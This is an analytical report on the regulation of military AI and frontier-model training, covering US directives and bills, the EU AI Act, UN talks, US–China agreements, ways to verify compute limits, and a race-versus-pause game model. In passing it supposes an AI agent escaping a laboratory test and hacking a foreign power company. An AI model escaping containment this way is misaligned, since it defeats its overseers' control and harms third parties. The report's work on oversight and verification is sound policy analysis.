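Most rules on military AI cover weapons and how soldiers use them, not the training of frontier models. A few civilian laws, mainly the European Union's AI Act, do cover training but exempt military work. A laboratory that sells the same model to the public and to an army still has to follow those laws, but a model trained only for an army could be exempt from almost all of them.

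| Rule | Who has to follow it | Who enforces it | Does it cover the training of frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | US armed forces | The Pentagon itself | No |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon | Congress | Only the security of suppliers |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed | Nobody | Perhaps, but it is voluntary |
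| UN resolutions, the Political Declaration and REAIM | Nobody, legally | Nobody | No |
| Law of war | Everyone fighting a war | Mainly each country's own courts | No |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply AI in the EU | The European Commission, for general-purpose models | Yes, except for purely military ones |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | The state's attorney general | Yes, with an exception for federal activity |

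### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it was last revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". This excludes an armed drone whose pilot chooses each target, however advanced its software. A warship's missile defences in automatic mode meet the definition, though most defensive systems of this kind can skip the directive's senior review.

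The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions. A few senior officials, including the country's second-highest military officer, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts and again before troops receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in an urgent case.

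None of this bans a weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense (2023), and nobody has to approve each attack. The 2023 revision added nine pages, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the legal and ethical problems. The phrase about human judgment has no clear definition. The right amount of judgment depends on the weapon, since a gun that shoots down missiles has seconds to act and a drone may search for an hour, but this leaves the Pentagon to decide in each case whether it has obeyed its own rule.

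Frontier models mostly fall outside the directive. If Claude or Gemini recommends a target and an officer approves the strike, no autonomous weapon is involved. The directive also exempts software for cyberattacks, which frontier models are increasingly good at.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover software that picks targets and sends weapons to attack them, even when the software isn't part of any weapon. This makes sense for a program that commands a hundred drones, because the decision to kill would happen there. But CSIS would also include any AI agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries. Just Security prefers to tighten the existing definitions. Either change would apply only when the Pentagon used a model, long after a laboratory had trained it.

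On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update might radically change the American approach to AI in war. The deadline passed in early September, and no new text seems to have become public by late November.

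### Rules that work through contracts

Through the June memorandum, the government also uses its buying power to influence how companies design their models. Agencies must ensure that no company can switch off or substantially change a military AI system without the government's approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. A laboratory that wants military customers may design its products to meet these requirements, but one that can do without such customers, as Anthropic could, does not have to.

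The memorandum replaced one from 2024 in which Biden asked government scientists to test at least two frontier models before release, if the developers agreed. Executive Order 14409 now offers a voluntary arrangement for models that are good at hacking.

One Pentagon rule deals directly with training. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, approved AI services for writing the Pentagon's own software have had to guarantee by contract that the department's data and prompts won't be used to train models for outside customers. This keeps some text out of a laboratory's training data but doesn't limit how large or capable its next model can be.

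### What Congress has required

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year to set policy for the Pentagon. The act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must report to Congress by the end of January 2027 and plan for AI more advanced than any that existed at the time, including AGI, which US laws rarely mention. Its job is to work out how the Pentagon should adopt and oversee such systems, but it has no power over the laboratories that might build them.

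Another section of the same act affects AI laboratories more directly, by requiring the Pentagon to write security standards for companies that develop or host AI for it. The standards must cover threats such as theft, tampering and disloyal staff. Once they are in contracts, they could make it harder for China to steal a frontier model.

The act for fiscal 2027 could go further, but it was not yet law in November. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee approved text in June requiring that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. Such records might have helped investigators of the Minab strike if the rules had covered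 Maven. The text would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

A law of this kind would be harder to drop than a directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite alone. It would still need people to carry it out, and the committee gave much of this work to the Pentagon's testing office, which Hegseth had already cut. The 2027 budget request would reduce that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

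The House passed its own version on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* explains that it would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents during development, testing and use. The programme would apply only within the Pentagon, so OpenAI would not have to report under it if an agent escaped during one of the company's own training runs.

The Senate never voted on its bill, and staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise in November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. The Democrats, who won both chambers on 3 November, would then start again. The Senate's text on autonomous weapons could well come back, because it largely follows a bill by Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the committee.

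### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence targets frontier AI more directly than any of the Pentagon's rules do. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The accord, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out four layers of safety controls for advanced AI, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the layers include internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

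An auditor who could examine a model during training might learn far more than a Pentagon tester who sees the finished model. But the Accord is voluntary, and no law penalises a company that breaks it. Trump called the Accord "self-policing and morally binding".

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate his AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His three co-leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

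Trump gave the group no stated power to license or stop a training run. Its members have some power through their own agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can sue companies that deceive consumers. But the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as the vice president stressed on the day of the Accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Michael also buys frontier AI for the armed forces and wants it quickly, so he has a reason to oppose anything that would delay it.

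### Geneva and the United Nations

The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Any of the 128 members can block a new rule because decisions need the consent of all of them, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

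A review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Before the conference, the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, so the conference mostly gave them more time on the main dispute.

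The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, without the consensus rule. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that some observers and former military officials think states should prepare for this. Countries negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty this way. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither, and five European countries near Russia have recently left the landmine treaty.

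The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions on weapons without consensus, but they aren't binding. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. A separate resolution from 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage, including design and development, but it added no new duty.

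Even a strict treaty from Geneva would probably not restrict frontier laboratories either, because it would cover weapons that choose and attack targets. The protocol on blinding lasers, similarly, does not restrict the makers of ordinary lasers.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The Biden administration preferred promises without legal force, and in 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries have endorsed. These countries promise to check that AI weapons are legal, to have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. China and Russia have not endorsed it, and nobody inspects the endorsing countries to check that they comply.

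The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits have lost the support of the United States and China. Both were among the roughly 60 governments that endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in September 2024, but China declined. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed a list of 20 principles. The United States and China both refused.

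These totals aren't quite comparable, because the documents became more specific and so harder to sign. But the principles cover matters both countries already claim to respect, such as human responsibility for weapons and clear chains of command. If they won't sign even a non-binding list like this, an agreement to limit their most capable models would be much harder to reach.

### Is the law of war enough?

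Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the law of war already covers these weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. These duties apply whatever the technology, so deliberately attacking a school is a crime whether a pilot or a program picks the target. A weapon that nobody can aim at a specific target is also illegal. These governments add that a new treaty might ban weapons that turn out to be more accurate than people, while the worst governments ignored it.

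This is a good argument against the claim that autonomous weapons exist in a legal vacuum, but it is less convincing on how a commander can obey the law while using one. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. Suppose an officer launches a drone to search a stretch of road for two hours and attack any military lorry. The road is empty at launch, but ninety minutes later the drone finds a lorry beside a crowded bus. The officer could not have weighed the risk to the bus passengers when he launched the drone, and the drone may be unable to do so itself. The Red Cross therefore wants binding limits on autonomous weapons, including a ban on unpredictable ones and on those that target people.

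Punishing anyone afterwards is also difficult. War crimes generally require some degree of intent or knowledge. The officer never meant to hit the bus, and the programmer may not have either. The country is still responsible for the attack, even if no individual is criminally liable.

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review the legality of a new weapon while they develop or buy it. The United States never joined that protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. In September 2026 Hegseth told reviewers to finish these checks on counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be plenty of time to review a radio jammer, but it would be very little for a weapon whose behaviour changes whenever its maker retrains the model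 inside it.

A new treaty rule that limited how long and over what area a weapon could search would be easier to follow than a general duty of proportionality, and it would give a court definite limits to check. A treaty would not solve every problem with the present law, however. It would probably not have applied to the Minab strike, because humans apparently approved the strike.

### When one model has civilian and military customers

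The EU AI Act covers the makers of general-purpose models, including American companies that offer them in Europe. The strictest duties apply to the most capable models, and the Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. GPT-4 was already above that line. Developers of these models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

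The Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that sells a model to both European businesses and a defence ministry must therefore still meet the Act's duties for that model. If the ministry adapts the model for targeting, the resulting system is exempt, but the Act would apply to any version the ministry later passed to the police. A system built only for the ministry would be exempt from the start.

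The exclusion has a legal basis in the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The Act's preamble also cites international law, including the law of war, as the more appropriate framework for military AI. That position is defensible for weapons in use, but this body of law barely covers the training of a very capable model, because training is not an attack and a general-purpose model is not a weapon.

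California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a similar gap. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish how they handle catastrophic risks, such as a terrorist misusing their model. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so it doesn't require developers to plan for harm from a lawful Pentagon operation.

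These civilian laws affect military AI mainly because armed forces buy commercial models. The makers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also wanted civilian customers, so they put their models through whatever tests European and Californian law required. A model that the Pentagon trained on its own computers, or paid a laboratory to train in secret, would have no such customers. Directive 3000.09 would apply only if somebody built the model into a weapon. The developer could use it to automate AI research, the activity most likely to start an intelligence explosion, without coming under any weapons rule.

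The Pentagon is not known to have trained its own frontier model. Its proposed AI Arsenal might give it enough computers to try, but the funding looks doubtful. Greenberg Traurig reports that the administration wanted $350 billion for defence in the reconciliation bill that would pay for the Arsenal, but the House's budget plan allows only $60 billion.

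## What further controls are proposed, and could they be verified?

The proposals range from a hotline between Washington and Beijing to a ban on building superintelligence. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed on the hotline and made a loose promise about human control of military AI. Inspectors could probably verify a limit on very large training runs, because these need tens of thousands of chips, but neither government has offered to let inspectors in. Limits on how armed forces use AI are much harder to verify, although governments can agree to them more easily.

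### Hotlines and talks

Confidence-building measures are meant to make war less likely through contact and openness, without limiting what anyone may build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2020 proposal by Michael Horowitz and colleagues that the leading AI countries should be more open with each other about military AI research.

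A hotline for AI could help if, for example, an agent escaped from an American laboratory's test and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would have to decide whether this was an attack, and an early warning might persuade them that it was an accident. To give that warning, the United States would have to admit an embarrassing failure and perhaps explain how it happened. A state could cheat by keeping quiet, or by reporting a deliberate attack as an accident.

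At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to restart talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

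ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Such a channel is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Former US officials told Chow that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses in AI. That gives Americans a good reason to attend, but also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round for 27 November.

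### Shared tests

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each could do this without handing over a model. US officials set a precedent in the 1960s when they openly described the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, hoping that the Soviet Union would fit similar ones.

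A shared standard for military models would require more. The two governments could agree, for instance, that no model may advise nuclear commanders until it has handled a thousand simulated false alarms without recommending an attack. This might keep out the most erratic models, but each side would lose some time and reveal which failures worried it most.

Cheating would be easy, because a government could test one version of a model and use another. Even an honest government could break the rule by accident, since retraining can change a model's behaviour and small changes in the wording of a prompt can change its advice. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for looking inside a model are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept. They want AI researchers to work on this with arms control specialists.

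### Limits on particular uses

Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said the agreement covered any "major military operation".

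A warship that shoots down missiles in automatic mode would break a rule about "any" decision, but not one about major operations. The second rule would also allow AI to choose thousands of individual targets once a person had approved the campaign.

No written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer than Bessent's: Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the promise would work.

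Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. Some academics want a firmer rule. According to Fujimoto and Benz, Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper that autonomous weapons that operate independently of humans be banned and that states agree on how to define levels of autonomy.

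A state that accepted such a ban would give up speed, and the ban would be very hard to verify. Two drones might differ only in a line of software that makes one of them wait for an operator's approval, and the owner could replace that software the day after an inspection. Records of human approvals would help investigators after a battle, but they would contain military secrets and a government could forge them.

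### Limits on training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 needed. People could keep using existing models. States would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and let inspectors monitor it.

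The ban would stop every company from training a new frontier model in the usual way. States would give up the economic and military value of those models and have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive buildings. A milder treaty could set a much higher limit, which would also be easier to verify because breaking it would take more equipment.

Suppose a state wants to finish a training run in 100 days and its chips work at 40% of their maximum speed. A run of 10^26 operations then needs about 29,000 H100s and about 41 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. Satellites can see a data centre of that size, its cooling equipment and power lines. A run of 10^24 operations needs only about 290 H100s and 0.4 megawatts, so the equipment would fit in an ordinary office building.

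Chips are probably the best thing to count, because few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Inspectors could give each chip a number at the factory and later check that it was where its owner said. But China is building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. They would also have to account for chips already sold, including smuggled ones.

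Knowing where the chips are does not show what they are being used for. To check this, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and that the developer keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, read their fingerprints and repeat small pieces of the training, rather than the whole run, to see whether the results matched.

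If a state secretly used 5% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 100 chips at random would miss the violation about 0.6% of the time. If it used 1%, they would miss it about 37% of the time. The method can't find chips the state hasn't declared.

Devices on the chips could do some of the verification. A chip could prove its rough location by answering a signal from a known site, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply came back within a thousandth of a second, the chip would have to be within 150 kilometres of that site. Engineers would still have to make such devices resistant to tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

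| What a state might hide | From outside | With inspectors or devices on chips |
|---|---|---|
| A very large data centre | Satellites can usually find it | Inspectors can count its chips |
| The purpose of a known data centre | Hidden | Chip records can show much of it |
| A few hundred undeclared chips | Mostly hidden | Inspectors need a tip-off or gaps in factory records |
| A better training method | Hidden | Mostly hidden |
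| Retraining an existing model for war | Hidden | Mostly hidden, because it needs few chips |

Better methods seriously weaken any fixed limit on compute. If they make each unit of compute three times as productive every year, as in the earlier example of a state project, a run of 10^24 operations will in about four years produce what takes 10^26 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into such methods. That ban would be much harder to enforce than the limit, because a researcher can think of a better method without using a computer.

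### Why nuclear weapons are easier to count

Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, each side could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads and inspect the other's forces 18 times a year. Inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts had to show them how many warheads it carried. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

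Telling a military AI model from a civilian one resembles a problem that arms inspectors have solved before. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was illegal under a 1987 treaty. The missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads emitted. Nobody has a similar detector for AI. A model retrained to plan bombing raids may be the same size as one that plans deliveries and run on the same chips.

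Software is also much easier to copy than a missile. A state that hides one copy of a frontier model, which might fit on a few hard drives, can later run it on as many chips as it can find. Most verification proposals therefore concentrate on training, which is slow and needs a lot of equipment, instead of the finished model.

Fujimoto and Benz list further differences between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI, and AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The START treaty of 1991 took nine years to negotiate. If training compute quadrupled every year for nine years, the largest training run would become about 260,000 times larger.

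Kissinger and Allison's other contrast is less convincing. They describe nuclear weapons as physical objects that need large facilities, and AI as digital work that advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. Some useful discoveries are made that way, but frontier training now depends on some of the largest industrial buildings in the world.

### Could a moratorium be in a state's own interest?

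The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. A ban would require states to give up the chance of a decisive lead, and a state could cheat by continuing in secret. Governments would also have to agree on a measurable sign that a project was getting too close to superintelligence, which is one reason treaty drafts use limits on training runs.

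Critics often say that a state would be foolish to stop, whatever its rival did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that this depends on how much the state fears losing control of the technology. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute.

In their game, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the advantage of winning. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, none of which gives that figure.

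Racing also improves a state's chances of winning. In one of the paper's examples, W is 1, so coming second is worth nothing. If two equal states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a state that races alone has an 82% chance. If C is 3, meaning that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good, the lone racer's average payoff if it wins is 0.85 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.40. Multiplying this by its 82% chance of winning gives an overall average payoff of 0.33. The formulas give the following average payoffs.

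| Outcome for one state | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only this state races | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| Only the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. When C is 10, each state does better by pausing, whether or not its rival pauses. When C is 3, each does better by copying its rival, so a joint pause and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.

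Verification matters most in that middle range, which runs from about 1.6 to 8.9 in this example. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too. The threshold falls to 48% at C = 3 and 20% at C = 5. The more a government fears superintelligence, the less reliable a treaty it can accept, though one with only slight fear needs a nearly perfect treaty.

The next table shows how large C must be before a state pauses in other situations. It uses the paper's formulas.

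| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, as above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal states, and a safe loss is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | Always | 1.0 |
| Follower with a 10% chance | 3.7 | 16.8 |

More uncertainty favours a pause because racing then improves a state's chances of winning by less. A large gap between the states can prevent a pause. If C is 2, a leader with a 90% chance of winning pauses, but the follower races because doing so raises its chance from 10% to 33%. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". If the United States is ahead, a moratorium may therefore depend more on Chinese leaders' fears than on American leaders' fears.

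The model's pause also differs slightly from a moratorium, because when both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, which is always safe. Under a moratorium nobody would build it, so a state that secretly broke the ban might be almost certain to win. If a world without superintelligence were worth 0.5 to each state, a certain win by cheating would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C. A state would then comply only if C were above about 2.3, instead of 1.6.

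Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. The two states choose only once, both consider losing control equally bad, and neither has voters or rival factions at home. Adding more states would probably make a pause harder to sustain, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Their evidence that governments are becoming more afraid is weak. It consists largely of open letters, opinion polls and government measures from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. Trump said in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", though with some bad elements. The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, however, has warned about an intelligence explosion. Neither statement gives a value for C, but the US government's C seems very unlikely to be high enough at present.

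### The case against new limits

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued against the superintelligence statement soon after it appeared. Roussel and colleagues quote his warning that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

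This objection is strong against the United States stopping alone but weaker against a treaty that binds both countries, so its supporters usually add that China would cheat. A good historical example is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Like AI, biology has many civilian uses, and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory.

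The treaty had no inspectors, however. Cheating was harder where a violation needed a large and distinctive building. In 1983 US satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a treaty on missile defence, and Soviet leaders eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. A data centre for a very large training run is more like the radar, while a laboratory working on better training methods is more like the vaccine factory. An AI treaty could therefore catch banned training runs, the most expensive kind of cheating, but miss banned research on training methods, which matters more after a few years.

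Critics also say that an agreement would put open societies at a disadvantage. An American engineer who discovered a secret training run could tell a journalist or a member of Congress, but a Chinese engineer who spoke out might go to prison. American violations would therefore probably come to light sooner, even under identical rules. This is a good reason for the United States to insist on inspections and chip counts instead of relying on promises. The objection is much stronger against the unwritten Shenzhen agreement than against a treaty with inspectors.

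A fixed limit has another disadvantage for the leading country, because its rival can keep improving until it reaches the same limit. Some Americans would rather win first and negotiate afterwards, as Aschenbrenner proposed. Amadori and colleagues observe that supporters of such plans do not confidently predict success and regard China as a serious contender. If the United States tried this and failed to get far enough ahead, its years of trying would have made an agreement harder to reach.

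The United States already has a reason to develop some of the tools for verification. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting advanced AI chips in other countries. To enforce those rules, officials need to know where the chips are and who is using them. Inspectors would need the same information to verify a limit on AI training. But China has little reason to trust a device that Americans designed to keep chips away from it. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or switched off remotely. Nvidia denied that they could.
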